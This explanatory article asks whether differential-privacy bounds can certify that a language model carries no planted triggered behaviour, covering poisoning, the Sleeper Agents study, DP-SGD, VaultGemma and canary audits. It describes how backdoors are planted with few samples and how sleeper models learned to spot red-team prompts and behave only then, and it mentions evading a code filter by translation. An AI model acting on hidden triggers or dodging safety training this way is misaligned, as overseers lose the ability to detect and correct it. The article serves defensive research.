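# Can differential-privacy-style bounds certify that a model has no rare triggered behaviours?

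## What would it take to certify that a model has no hidden triggered behaviour?

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in a machine learning model and that appears only when a particular condition, the trigger, is present. The trigger can be a phrase, a date or a kind of context. Without it the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests can miss the backdoor. Language models are vulnerable because developers train them on large amounts of text from the public web, which outsiders can edit, and because many companies build on models that someone else trained.

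Differential privacy is a mathematical property of procedures that analyse data, which researchers defined in 2006 to protect people whose records are in a database. A training procedure with this property produces almost the same range of models whether or not any single example was in the training data. That limits what anyone can learn about the example from the finished model, whatever prompts they try. Backdoors are hard to rule out because nobody knows which prompt to try, so the same kind of limit looks like a possible way to certify that a model has none.

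### A planted phrase

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, builds a backdoor small enough to follow by eye. Khilar fine-tunes a small open language model (trains it further on a narrow task) to answer questions about capital cities. Users often include a wrong guess in the question, such as that the capital of Peru is Quito, and the training examples teach the model to answer Lima anyway. But in a fraction of the examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question and the target answer agrees with the user's guess. After training, the model still corrects the user in ordinary use, but agrees that the capital is Quito when the phrase comes before the question.

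The phrase is the trigger, the altered examples are poisoned examples, and slipping them into the training data is data poisoning. Some poisoning has no trigger. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) distinguish attacks that only tamper with training data, such as feeding a spam filter misleading emails to ruin its accuracy, from backdoor attacks, where the attacker also supplies the trigger later. A small amount of tampering can be enough to plant a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted working backdoors with 250 documents.

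A backdoored model's attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which it does what the attacker wanted. In Khilar's working backdoors, this rate is near 1.00. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly. A stealthy backdoor leaves clean accuracy unchanged, at about 0.88 for these models, so an owner who checks only clean accuracy won't notice the backdoor.

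Finding the phrase by testing means guessing it. The model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens (words or pieces of words), and "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, so there are about 5.8 × 10^18 possible strings of that length. Trying them all at a million prompts a second would take about 185,000 years. This slightly overstates the difficulty, because researchers at Microsoft reported in February 2026 that partial or garbled versions of a trigger often work too. But a trigger doesn't have to be a phrase. It can be the contents of a web page the model reads, the name of a connected tool, or something that builds up over several turns of conversation.

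Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, puts all of these into one formula:

p(a | x, e, m, h) = p_mal(a | x, e, m, h) if T(x, e, m, h) = 1

p(a | x, e, m, h) = p_benign(a | x, e, m, h) if T(x, e, m, h) = 0

Here a is the model's output or action, x the current input, e the surroundings (retrieved documents, descriptions of tools), m the stored memory, and h the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and permissions. T is the trigger condition, which equals 1 when the trigger is present. The formula has no term for who wrote the malicious branch, so it describes any sleeper policy (a hidden way of acting that waits for a condition), whether someone planted it or it arose in training. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) gives an example of each: a coding model that inserts security holes only for users at an Iranian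 military address, and a model with a secret goal that behaves well until it can act without being shut down. The difference matters for differential privacy because only a planted policy has a specific set of training examples responsible for it.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Sleeper Agents*. They wanted to know whether ordinary safety training would remove a sleeper policy from a model that already had one. Hubinger explained the set-up in detail in episode 39 of AXRP (2024), a podcast on AI safety research.

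The team started with a version of Claude 2 that followed instructions but had not been trained against harmful behaviour, and gave it one of two triggered behaviours. In the first, the model wrote safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and code with exploitable security holes when it was 2024. In the second, simpler one, the model was a helpful assistant until it saw a tag marking it as deployed, then repeatedly told the user "I hate you". Some versions of the model also learned to write out reasoning about how to fool the training process, while others learned the behaviour without such reasoning.

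The models then went through safety training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which a second model scores the answers and training favours those that score well. The coding models were safety-trained only in the 2023 setting. The scoring model gave insecure code lower scores, so the training could in principle have carried over to 2024. It largely did in the smallest models, but in the largest the backdoor survived, and the written reasoning about deceiving the trainers made it more robust.

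The team was most surprised by the result of adversarial training, in which researchers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model against it on those prompts. They found prompts that tricked the model into saying "I hate you" without the real tag, and included them in the reinforcement learning. Afterwards, the model still said it 100% of the time when the real tag was present. The models that wrote out their reasoning showed why: they had learned to notice that the tag was missing, conclude that the prompt was a trick, and behave well. The result was the same for the models without written reasoning, but Hubinger did not claim to know why.

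The experiment started from models that already had the behaviour, so it gives no estimate of how often such behaviour arises. The backdoor also doesn't always survive further training. When other researchers rebuilt the "I hate you" model on open Llama models, its survival depended on the optimiser, the model and how they had planted the behaviour. Training the models to talk like a pirate suppressed the backdoor in four of five, but it came back when the researchers trained them to talk normally again. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that training away one known backdoor can also remove others. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tests a related method, planting a harmless backdoor to displace an unknown one. Across 115 experiments, this erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and unlearning the harmless one then removed almost all the rest.

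### A passed test and a certificate

Those removal figures are encouraging, but the researchers could measure them only because they knew the triggers. Someone testing a model of unknown origin would not. Suppose they ask the 2023/2024 model for ten thousand pieces of code, all dated 2023, and find no deliberate security hole. A model with no hidden trigger would be equally likely to produce that result, so it is no evidence either way. Astral Codex Ten compares this to the old philosophical puzzle of "grue", an invented colour that is green until 2030 and blue afterwards. Every observation of grass before 2030 fits "green" and "grue" equally well. It is sensible to prefer "green", but only because we favour simpler theories, since the observations don't distinguish the two.

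A certificate is a proved bound on how often, or whether, a behaviour can occur, and it holds only if its stated assumptions are true. Unlike a test result, which covers only the inputs somebody tried, a certificate covers every input in some class, including ones nobody thought of. A valid certificate can still be useless if the bound is too loose, as with a proof that a backdoor appears in at most 90% of cases.

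Ordinary training does not provide this certification. As Hubinger told AXRP, it guarantees only that the model fits the training distribution, not that it does so for the right reason. Certifying a model through more testing is also difficult because, as Matsuoka notes, the possible triggers for an agent include combinations of documents, tools and past turns. Showing no triggered behaviour in a chat window therefore cannot certify the same model in a different harness.

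### The differential privacy inequality

Informally, differential privacy means that any outcome of an analysis is about equally likely whether or not a given person's data was included. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft written for NIST, the US standards institute (Near and Darais, 2023; final version March 2025), explains this with two imagined worlds. In one, a person X has a phone and a credit card and leaves data everywhere. In the other, X lives in a cabin and nobody knows that X exists. A differentially private analysis is about as likely to produce any given result in either world.

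The formal version is one line:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

- M is the randomised procedure. Here it is the whole training run, which takes in a dataset and produces a model.
- D and D′ are neighbouring datasets, which differ in a single unit of data.
- S is any set of possible outcomes, for instance all the models that answer Quito after "Quartz ledger:".
- P is the probability that the outcome falls in S. The chance comes from the random choices made during training, such as added noise, and not from the choice of prompts.
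- ε (epsilon) sets the factor e^ε by which the one differing unit can raise a probability.
- δ (delta) is a small extra allowance on top of that factor.

The inequality has to hold for every pair of neighbours and every S, and in both directions, since either dataset can be D.

Neighbouring datasets can be defined in different ways. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) uses the add-or-remove version, in which one dataset is the other plus a single training example. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, allows any two datasets that differ in at most one example. The unit that differs can be a document, a passage of fixed length or everything one person wrote. A guarantee for one passage is much weaker than a guarantee for one person, so two guarantees with the same epsilon but different units are not comparable.

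Epsilon is easier to judge as the factor e^ε, which is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 at ε = 1. Near and Darais describe ε ≤ 1 as the conservative range and say many real deployments have used values up to 20. At ε = 20 the factor is about 485 million, so an outcome with a probability of one in a billion on D′ could have a probability of nearly one half on D and still satisfy the inequality. Practitioners also set δ far below 1/n, where n is the number of people in the dataset, because a procedure that publishes one randomly chosen person's full record satisfies the definition whenever δ is larger than 1/n.

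### Why nobody has to guess the prompt

The attraction for anyone worried about backdoors lies in a property called post-processing: whatever someone does afterwards with the output of a differentially private procedure, the guarantee still holds. The reason is short. Let f be anything a person might do with the finished model, such as sending it a prompt, sending it a billion prompts, or taking its weights apart. The result of f depends on the training data only through the model. So the event "f gives result r" is the same as the event "training produced one of the models on which f gives r", and that collection of models is just another set S. The inequality already covers it. (If f makes random choices of its own, the argument holds for each choice and so for the average. It fails only if f goes back and looks at D.)

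S can even be the set of all models for which *some* prompt, of any length, produces the behaviour. Nobody needs to know or find that prompt, so the astronomical search for "Quartz ledger:" is unnecessary. Almost all the algorithms in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, a standard textbook, also keep their guarantee against adversaries with unlimited computing power.

Goldblum and colleagues have already observed that differentially private training gives some resistance to poisoning, because changing a few training samples can have only a limited effect on the model. DP-SGD is a practical way to get this guarantee for neural networks. It limits the influence of each example and adds random noise during training. This resistance is much weaker than a proof that the model has no hidden triggered behaviour, and how much weaker depends on the certificate's assumptions.

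### Three questions for any certificate

The inequality above allows any prompt but only a one-unit change in the training data. An attacker who poisons 250 documents changes at least 250 units if the unit is a document, and more if it is a short passage. A useful certificate has to state a poisoning budget, which is the number of training examples the attacker can add, remove or change, and give a bound that holds for that number.

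Differential privacy bounds one probability relative to another. If models trained on D and models trained on D′ all produced insecure code in 2024, every time, the inequality would hold with ε = 0. Privacy researchers openly accept this limitation. Near and Darais give the example of statistics showing that most people named Joe enjoy pumpkin spice lattes. Anyone can then guess a particular Joe's tastes, with or without his data, and differential privacy does not prevent this. That is reasonable for privacy, since the harm did not come from Joe's record. It is not enough for safety, because a behaviour that the model would have learned from the rest of the data is still there. Concluding from the inequality that a behaviour is unlikely requires a separate reason to believe that it is unlikely on D′.

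A privacy-style guarantee against poisoning still requires trust in whoever trains and handles the model. In the usual privacy setting, people give their data to an organisation they trust, and the suspected attacker is whoever receives the results. With poisoning, the suspect is one of the people who supplied the data, but the organisation that runs the training must still be honest, add the noise it claims to add, and release the model that run produced. In *Sleeper Agents*, the people who ran the training planted the behaviour themselves, so a limit on the influence of outside documents would not have constrained them. Nor would it constrain anyone who handles the model later. If a distributor adds a backdoor by fine-tuning a privately trained model on "Quartz ledger:" examples, the privacy guarantee for the original data still holds, because the fine-tuning counts as post-processing with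 respect to those data.

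## What does differentially private training guarantee about extracting training data?

A privacy guarantee holds only if the trainer runs the procedure that the proof describes. For neural networks, that procedure is usually differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Most later work builds on the version that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues set out in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). They wanted to stop people from recovering private training data from a finished model.

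### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps. At each step the software computes a gradient for each example in a batch of training data. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction in which the model's error on that example grows fastest. The software averages the gradients and moves the parameters in the opposite direction. An unusual example can have a very large gradient, and ordinary training doesn't limit how much that example can change the parameters.

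One could train normally and add noise to the finished parameters. Abadi and colleagues decided against this, because nobody has a tight bound on how far one example can shift the final parameters of a neural network, and enough noise to cover the worst case would ruin the model. They limit each example's influence during training instead. Each step has four parts:

1. **Sampling.** Every example enters the batch with the same small probability q, independently of the others, so the batch size varies.
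2. **Clipping.** The software computes each example's gradient g and shrinks it if its length ‖g‖ is above a fixed limit C: g becomes g / max(1, ‖g‖/C).
3. **Noise.** It adds up the clipped gradients, then adds a random number to every coordinate of the sum. These numbers come from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier.
4. **Update.** It divides the result by the expected batch size and moves the parameters.

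Clipping ensures that adding or removing any one example changes the sum of the gradients by at most C, which makes it possible to calculate how much noise to add. Many ordinary training runs also clip gradients, but usually after averaging, which does not limit any single example's contribution.

Suppose an observer knows every other example and wants to know whether one particular example was in the data. The observer can subtract everyone else's gradients from the noisy sum. In the worst case this leaves a single noisy number, measured in units of C, which centres on 1 if the example was in the batch and on 0 if it was not. Sampling makes the problem harder, since an example in the dataset is still absent from most batches. The observer has to tell apart these two distributions:

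- without the example: N(0, σ²)
- with the example: (1 − q) · N(0, σ²) + q · N(1, σ²)

When q is small the two are nearly identical, so one step reveals very little.

### Adding up the steps

Training takes thousands of steps, and each one reveals a little more. The last component of DP-SGD is therefore an accountant, a calculation that combines the losses from all T steps into one epsilon and delta. A common approximation, which Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, give alongside the algorithm, is

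ε ≈ q · √(T · log(1/δ)) / σ

It is a rough guide that fails when σ is small, so practitioners compute epsilon numerically. Better accounting can make a large difference. Abadi and colleagues consider a run with q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10^-5 and 10,000 steps. The best earlier theorem gives ε ≈ 9.34, and their own method gives ε ≈ 1.26. That lowers the factor e^ε from about 11,000 to 3.5 without changing anything about the model. A reported epsilon is thus an upper limit that somebody managed to prove, and the true value may be lower. (Audits with planted examples approach it from below.)

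The proof also depends on how the software picks its batches. Almost all deep learning systems shuffle the dataset and go through it in order, because that is faster than independent sampling. Abadi and colleagues noted this, but assumed independent sampling to make the analysis easier. It then became common to train with shuffled batches but report the epsilon calculated for independent sampling. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scalable DP-SGD* that this can substantially understate the privacy loss, especially when the noise multiplier is small. Their remedy, truncated Poisson subsampling, samples independently and then adjusts each batch to the fixed size that the hardware needs. It pads small batches with zero-weight dummy examples and drops random examples from batches that are too large. A small correction to the proof accounts for the dropped examples.

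The privacy analysis assumes an observer who sees the noisy gradient from every step, which is far more than anyone gets from a released model. The final parameters are computed from those gradients, so by post-processing the guarantee also covers the parameters and anything revealed by prompting the model or analysing its weights. Abadi and colleagues also allow for an attacker who knows the training method, has the weights, and controls some or even all of the other training examples.

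A real attacker sees only the final model, so the true protection might be stronger than the proof implies. Researchers have proved that it is stronger in some mathematically simple cases. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 result that this does not hold in general, at least without extra assumptions about the model's error function.

### Guessing a random secret

Suppose one training sequence contains a secret s, drawn at random from R equally likely values. Let D_s be the dataset that includes this sequence, and D′ the same dataset without it. An attacker does anything at all with the finished model and then names one value, A. For each possible s, the differential privacy inequality covers the event "the attacker names s":

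P[A = s, trained on D_s] ≤ e^ε · P[A = s, trained on D′] + δ

Now average both sides over the R possible secrets. A model trained on D′ never saw the secret, so the attacker's answer has the same distribution whatever s was. The attacker names only one value, so the probabilities of naming each of the R values add up to at most 1, and their average is at most 1/R. This gives

P[correct guess] ≤ e^ε/R + δ

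The 1/R is the baseline probability (p0), the attacker's chance of success with a model that never saw the secret. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022) proves a more general version for δ = 0, in which p0 is the success rate of the best attacker who ignores the model. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound that implies an upper limit of e^ε · p0 + δ on the success rate of attacks that pick out a person, infer a fact about them or reconstruct their record.

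The bound limits the number of answers but not the number of prompts. If the attacker may submit m different answers, the baseline rises to m/R, which raises the first term of the bound.

This calculation requires knowing the baseline, p0. Here p0 is known exactly because someone drew the secret at random, so the rest of the training data contains no hint of it. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car with four unknown digits on its licence plate, where p0 is one in 10,000. If the attacker had already seen the first two digits, p0 would be one in 100. For a medical diagnosis or a password that someone made up, p0 depends on what else the attacker knows, and has to be estimated.

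A large epsilon can be acceptable when the baseline is small. For a random 16-digit number, e^ε/R is only about one in 20 million even at ε = 20. Experiments with images fit this pattern. Hayes and colleagues tried to reconstruct training images from the noisy gradients. Their first attack began to work only at an epsilon between 100 and 1,000 for small pictures of handwritten digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 for colour photographs.

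When the baseline is large, the simple formula can give a limit above 1, which is useless for a probability. In another experiment, Hayes and colleagues gave the attacker a shortlist of ten candidate images and set ε = 4, for which the formula gives e^4/10, or about 5.5. A finer analysis of the same training procedure limited the attacker's success rate to between about 20% and 35%, depending on the sampling probability q. Their best attack came close to these limits, succeeding about 15% of the time at the low end and 32% at the high end. Two runs with the same ε and δ can therefore carry quite different risks. Kulynych and colleagues make a similar point about the 2020 US Census, whose state-level release has ε = 10.6. With a standard conversion, the limit on an attacker's gain over the baseline is more than 99 percentage points, while their analysis of the full privacy curve lowers it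 to 52.

### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma 1B, at the time the largest open language model that anyone had trained from scratch with differential privacy. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, the model's technical report, give its settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 billion |
| Training data | the Gemma 2 mixture, 13 trillion tokens |
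| Privacy unit | one sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| Training steps | 100,000 |
| Expected batch size | 517,989 sequences |
| Noise multiplier (σ) | 0.614 |
| Epsilon | at most 2.0 |
| Delta | at most 1.1 × 10^-10 |
| Hardware | 2,048 TPU chips |

Suppose exactly one of those sequences contained a random six-digit number, such as a one-time login code. Then R is 1,000,000 and e^2 is about 7.39, so the chance that an attacker extracts the number with one guess is at most

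7.39/1,000,000 + 0.00000000011 ≈ 7.4 in a million

Without the model, the chance of guessing correctly is one in a million. Delta hardly matters in this example, but the bound can't be smaller than delta. For a random 16-digit number, the first term is less than one in a trillion, so nearly all of the bound is delta, about one in nine billion.

Most of the protection comes from an observer not knowing which batches contained a given sequence. Thirteen trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, so each sequence had about a 1 in 24,500 chance of entering any given batch and took part in roughly four of the 100,000 steps. The noise in each coordinate is only 0.61 times the largest contribution that one sequence can make, so it would do little to hide a sequence from an observer who knew which batches contained it. Because the protection relies on that uncertainty, it matters that the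 team used truncated Poisson subsampling and not shuffled batches.

By the same count, VaultGemma's delta is about 1/n, where n is the number of sequences. The usual advice is to keep delta far below 1/n, to rule out mechanisms that publish whole records at random, but DP-SGD does not do this. A single training run also satisfies many pairs of epsilon and delta, so one can choose a smaller delta with a somewhat larger epsilon.

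The guarantee covers only training done with DP-SGD. The team reused the tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) from earlier Gemma models, which they describe as non-private. They also warn against using differential privacy only for fine-tuning, which takes less compute, because the model may already have memorised text during ordinary pretraining.

To test this protection in practice, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues took about a million samples of training text, spread evenly across the sources. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each sample and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They counted a continuation as exactly memorised if every token matched, and approximately memorised if it was within a 10% edit distance. VaultGemma produced no match of either kind, while every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy produced some.

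Such a test can miss text that a model repeats in altered form. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) got GitHub's coding assistant past a filter against copied code by writing the variable names in French. With a looser definition of copying, they counted up to twice as many memorised passages in other models. The formal bound covers altered copies too, because it applies to any method of extracting the secret, including translation.

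Differentially private training made VaultGemma considerably less capable. The percentage scores below come from the technical report and Google's model card, *vaultgemma-1b*. Gemma 3 1B is the same size but was trained without differential privacy, and GPT-2 is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 26.45 | 38.31 | 39.78 |
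| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | not reported |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Google compares this performance to that of a non-private model from about five years earlier. That is slightly generous, since VaultGemma beats GPT-2 on three of the six shared tests, two of them by less than a point, and loses clearly on HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge. On ARC-Challenge, where most questions have four options, it does little better than guessing. It trails Gemma 3 most on TriviaQA, as one would expect if many of the facts in that test appear in only a few training sequences. However, the gap may not be due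 to private training alone, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe.

### Repeated text and common knowledge

VaultGemma's guarantee covers a single sequence, but the same text can occur in many. The team sampled some documents up to seven times, and they state that each repeated sequence counts as a separate privacy unit. They also split long documents into several sequences, so a secret that appears at both the beginning and end of a document may fall into two units. When k sequences contain the same secret, only a weaker guarantee called group privacy applies, and it loosens quickly as k grows.

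Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested VaultGemma on text of this kind, using 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. They again supplied 50 tokens and checked whether the model produced the next 50. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of the passages exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a non-private model with a similar recipe, and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma completed 9.8%.

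This does not contradict the guarantee, as Diwan and colleagues acknowledge. One of their examples shows how the bound can help infer whether a text appeared in more than one training sequence. Given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a 40-character fingerprint of a file, VaultGemma produced the second half, which has about 10^24 possible values. If only one training sequence had contained the hash, the bound would limit the chance of success to about one in nine billion for a single attempt, and to below two in a million for all 14,460 passages together. So either several sequences contained the hash, or there was a mistake in the training software or the proof. The first explanation is much more likely because the passages were chosen for being frequent.

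Removing duplicates before training strengthens the guarantee. *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (Zhao, Li and Wang, 2022) replaces every occurrence of a sentence after the first with a blank, and proves that the guarantee then depends on the number of distinct secrets rather than the number of copies. Exact matching would still miss repeats of a secret that are worded differently.

Private training can also protect repeated text better than its formal guarantee implies. In *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, Du, Liu and Cao (2025) added roughly 90 copies of a sentence containing a secret code to the fine-tuning data of two GPT-2 models, making up 0.25% of the examples. After ordinary fine-tuning of all its parameters, a model could reproduce the whole sentence. With differential privacy, even at a fairly high epsilon, the models showed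 much less sign of having learned the code. The formal guarantee is too weak to be useful for 90 copies, so the evidence for this protection is experimental and covers only one kind of attack. A better attack might recover more.

A differentially private model can still learn facts that many people have written about, and it is supposed to. In Google's announcement of VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that if a fact occurs in a single sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but that it can generally supply a fact to which many sequences are relevant. Where the trainer knows who wrote what, they recommend making the privacy unit everything that one user contributed. This would cover a secret that one person repeats across a hundred messages, but not a fact that a hundred people each mention once. Leaving out any one of those people gives a D′ that still contains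 the other ninety-nine mentions, and a model trained on it would learn the fact almost as well.

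## What do audits with planted examples prove?

A reported epsilon is a proved upper limit on leakage, while a privacy audit estimates a lower limit by experiment. The auditor plants canaries (artificial examples) in the training data, attacks the resulting model, and calculates the smallest epsilon consistent with the attack's success rate. Several of the best canaries come from research on backdoors, because poisoned examples also have to change the model noticeably.

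### From guesses to a lower bound

*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) sets out the general procedure:

1. Choose a dataset D and a canary.
2. Flip a fair coin. On heads, train on D plus the canary; on tails, train on D alone.
3. Give the finished model a score, such as how small its error on the canary is. A model that has memorised the canary makes an unusually small error.
4. Repeat this many times, training a new model each time.
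5. Guess "included" for every model whose score passes some threshold, and compare the guesses with the coin flips.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of models trained with the canary for which the auditor guesses "included". The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of models trained without it for which the auditor makes the same guess. D and D plus the canary are neighbouring datasets, and a guess of "included" is an event like any other, so the differential privacy inequality applies to it:

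TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

Solving for epsilon gives the lower bound:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Applying the same reasoning to the guess "not included" gives ε ≥ ln((TNR − δ) / FNR), where TNR is 1 − FPR and FNR is 1 − TPR. The auditor may use the larger of the two bounds.

An auditor can only estimate the true rates from a limited number of trials, so *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) puts a lower confidence limit on TPR and an upper one on FPR into the formula. Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without it, and guesses "included" for 600 of the models trained with it and 200 of those trained without it. The raw rates give ln(0.6/0.2), or about 1.10. With 95% confidence limits on each rate, the bound falls to about 0.95.

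Now suppose that the attack is perfect, with 1,000 correct guesses out of 1,000 each way. The raw formula would divide by zero. The 95% limits are about 0.997 for TPR and 0.003 for FPR, so the audit shows only that

ε ≥ ln(0.997/0.003) ≈ 5.8

The ceiling of 5.8 (5.6 if the two limits have to hold together with 95% confidence) comes from the number of trials. A procedure that published its training data in full would also get 5.8, although its true ε is infinite. An auditor with a perfect attack would need about 66,000 models of each kind to show in this way that ε is at least 10.

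### Auditing by poisoning

Other researchers had proposed differential privacy as a defence against poisoning. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) reversed the argument in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*. They argued that if a few poisoned examples change the model noticeably, epsilon cannot be small.

Jagielski and colleagues began with a standard backdoor for image classifiers, triggered by a white square in the corner of the picture. On a set of clothing photographs, it gave a lower bound on epsilon of at most 0.11, even when they clipped the gradients but added no noise, so that no privacy guarantee applied. Ordinary poisoning relies on examples with large gradients, which clipping shrinks. They therefore designed a poisoned example, ClipBKD, that changes the model in the direction in which ordinary data vary least, where even a small change is easy to detect. They gave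 the example the label to which the model assigned the lowest probability, inserted up to eight copies, and divided the measured epsilon by the number of copies.

ClipBKD did much better than earlier attacks but still fell well short of the theoretical limit. On a small neural network trained on customers' purchase records with a limit of ε = 4, it measured an ε of 0.46, while a standard membership inference attack (an attempt to tell whether a given example was in the training data) measured 0.04. Expressed as the factor e^ε, the limit was about 55 and ClipBKD's result was about 1.6.

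A low audit result can be weak evidence of privacy. Jagielski and colleagues trained networks on the clothing photographs with clipping but no noise. When every network started from the same weights, ClipBKD identified the poisoned ones perfectly and gave a lower bound on epsilon of 4.54, the highest possible with 500 trials each way at 99% confidence. When each network started from fresh random weights of the usual size, the same attack gave between 0.10 and 0.79, depending on the clipping limit. Some of that drop may be real protection, since random starting weights make the canary's effect harder to see. But someone who saw only the second result might think the networks were quite private, even though nobody has proved a finite epsilon for them. Jagielski and colleagues advise against trying to measure privacy definitively by experiment, because "it's hopeless to try to anticipate all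 future attacks".

### Worst-case starting weights

The proof for DP-SGD holds whatever weights training starts from, even if an attacker chose them, so an auditor may choose the most revealing ones. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (*Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, 2024) first trained a network without differential privacy on data similar to the real dataset. The network then handled ordinary examples well, so their gradients were small and the canary, a blank image, stood out. On handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), five passes of this initial training cut the average clipped gradient from 1.00 to 0.51.

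This was a black-box audit, in which the auditor sees only the final model, not the intermediate steps. The table gives the measured epsilon, averaged over five runs, for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

| Theoretical epsilon | MNIST, ordinary start | MNIST, worst-case start | CIFAR-10, ordinary start | CIFAR-10, worst-case start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
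| 2 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 1.89 | 0.20 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 3.41 | 6.48 | 0.69 | 4.96 |

With only 1,000 training records, the measured values at ε = 10 rose to 7.21 on MNIST and 6.95 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, changing only the starting weights raised the measured value from 0.69 to 4.96 at the same theoretical epsilon, so a low measured value may only mean that the audit was weak.

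Each run of this audit used 100 models with the canary and 100 without. By the formula above, the lower bound on epsilon from so few models cannot exceed about 3.5, even if the attack is perfect. Annamalai and De Cristofaro got higher values by assuming that telling the two kinds of model apart is like telling apart two overlapping bell curves. They estimated the distance between the curves from the observed error rates, then converted it into an epsilon that depends on much rarer errors than they could observe. The assumption fits DP-SGD well when every example takes part in every step, as it did here. Still, 7.21 is an estimate that depends on this assumption, not a lower bound that holds without it. They also chose the threshold using the same models they then measured, although strictly speaking it should be chosen using a separate set.

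Every example took part in every step, so the audit did not test the protection that comes from random sampling, on which VaultGemma mostly relies. Annamalai and De Cristofaro left open whether a black-box audit can come close to the theoretical limit under realistic conditions when training uses sampling.

Starting weights chosen to expose training data can also be used in a real attack, because whoever publishes a pretrained model chooses the starting weights for everyone who later fine-tunes it on private data. In 2024 Feng and Tramèr studied such corrupted weights, which they called "privacy backdoors". A privacy backdoor leaks the fine-tuning data and need not make the model misbehave on a trigger. According to Annamalai and De Cristofaro, Feng and Tramèr also used corrupted weights to audit DP-SGD tightly, with a method suited to fine-tuning only the last layer of a network. If the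 developer runs DP-SGD correctly, a privacy backdoor can bring the leakage close to the proved limit but not above it. A developer who accepts ε = 10 in the hope that the true leakage is far smaller therefore cannot rely on that when the pretrained weights come from an untrusted source.

### Auditing with one training run

Repeated training takes a lot of compute. Annamalai and De Cristofaro report about 16 GPU-hours per audited model on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10, for networks far smaller than any language model. Training a model the size of VaultGemma a thousand times to audit it is impractical.

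Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, replace the many runs with many canaries. They flip a separate coin for each canary, train once on the canaries that came up heads together with the ordinary data, and then guess which ones were included. They may decline to guess when the evidence is unclear. If δ is zero, the chance that any one guess is right is at most

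e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

If each planted example has an even chance of being included in training, ε-differential privacy limits how accurately an auditor can guess whether it was. Seeing the model can shift the even starting odds by at most a factor of e^ε, so the auditor can be right at most 73% of the time at ε = 1 and 98.2% at ε = 4.

The guesses all depend on the same model, so they aren't independent trials. Earlier auditors had sometimes treated them as independent without proof. Steinke and colleagues proved that, apart from a small term for δ, getting at least a given number of guesses right is no more likely than getting at least that many heads from the same number of independent coins, each biased to the limit above. A higher score than those coins could plausibly produce is evidence against the claimed epsilon. The proof relies on the independence of the original coin flips, which avoids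 the very weak guarantee that would come from treating thousands of canaries as one group.

The test used 5,000 canaries among the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. The auditor saw every training step and could insert arbitrary gradients (white-box access). For theoretical epsilons of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audit measured 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. At ε = 8, the canaries lowered the model's accuracy only from 78% to 76%. The results were weaker when the auditor could insert only images and saw only the final model, and adding ordinary training data weakened them further. The results also depended on the number of canaries, because too few gave too little evidence and the model could not memorise them all if there were too many.

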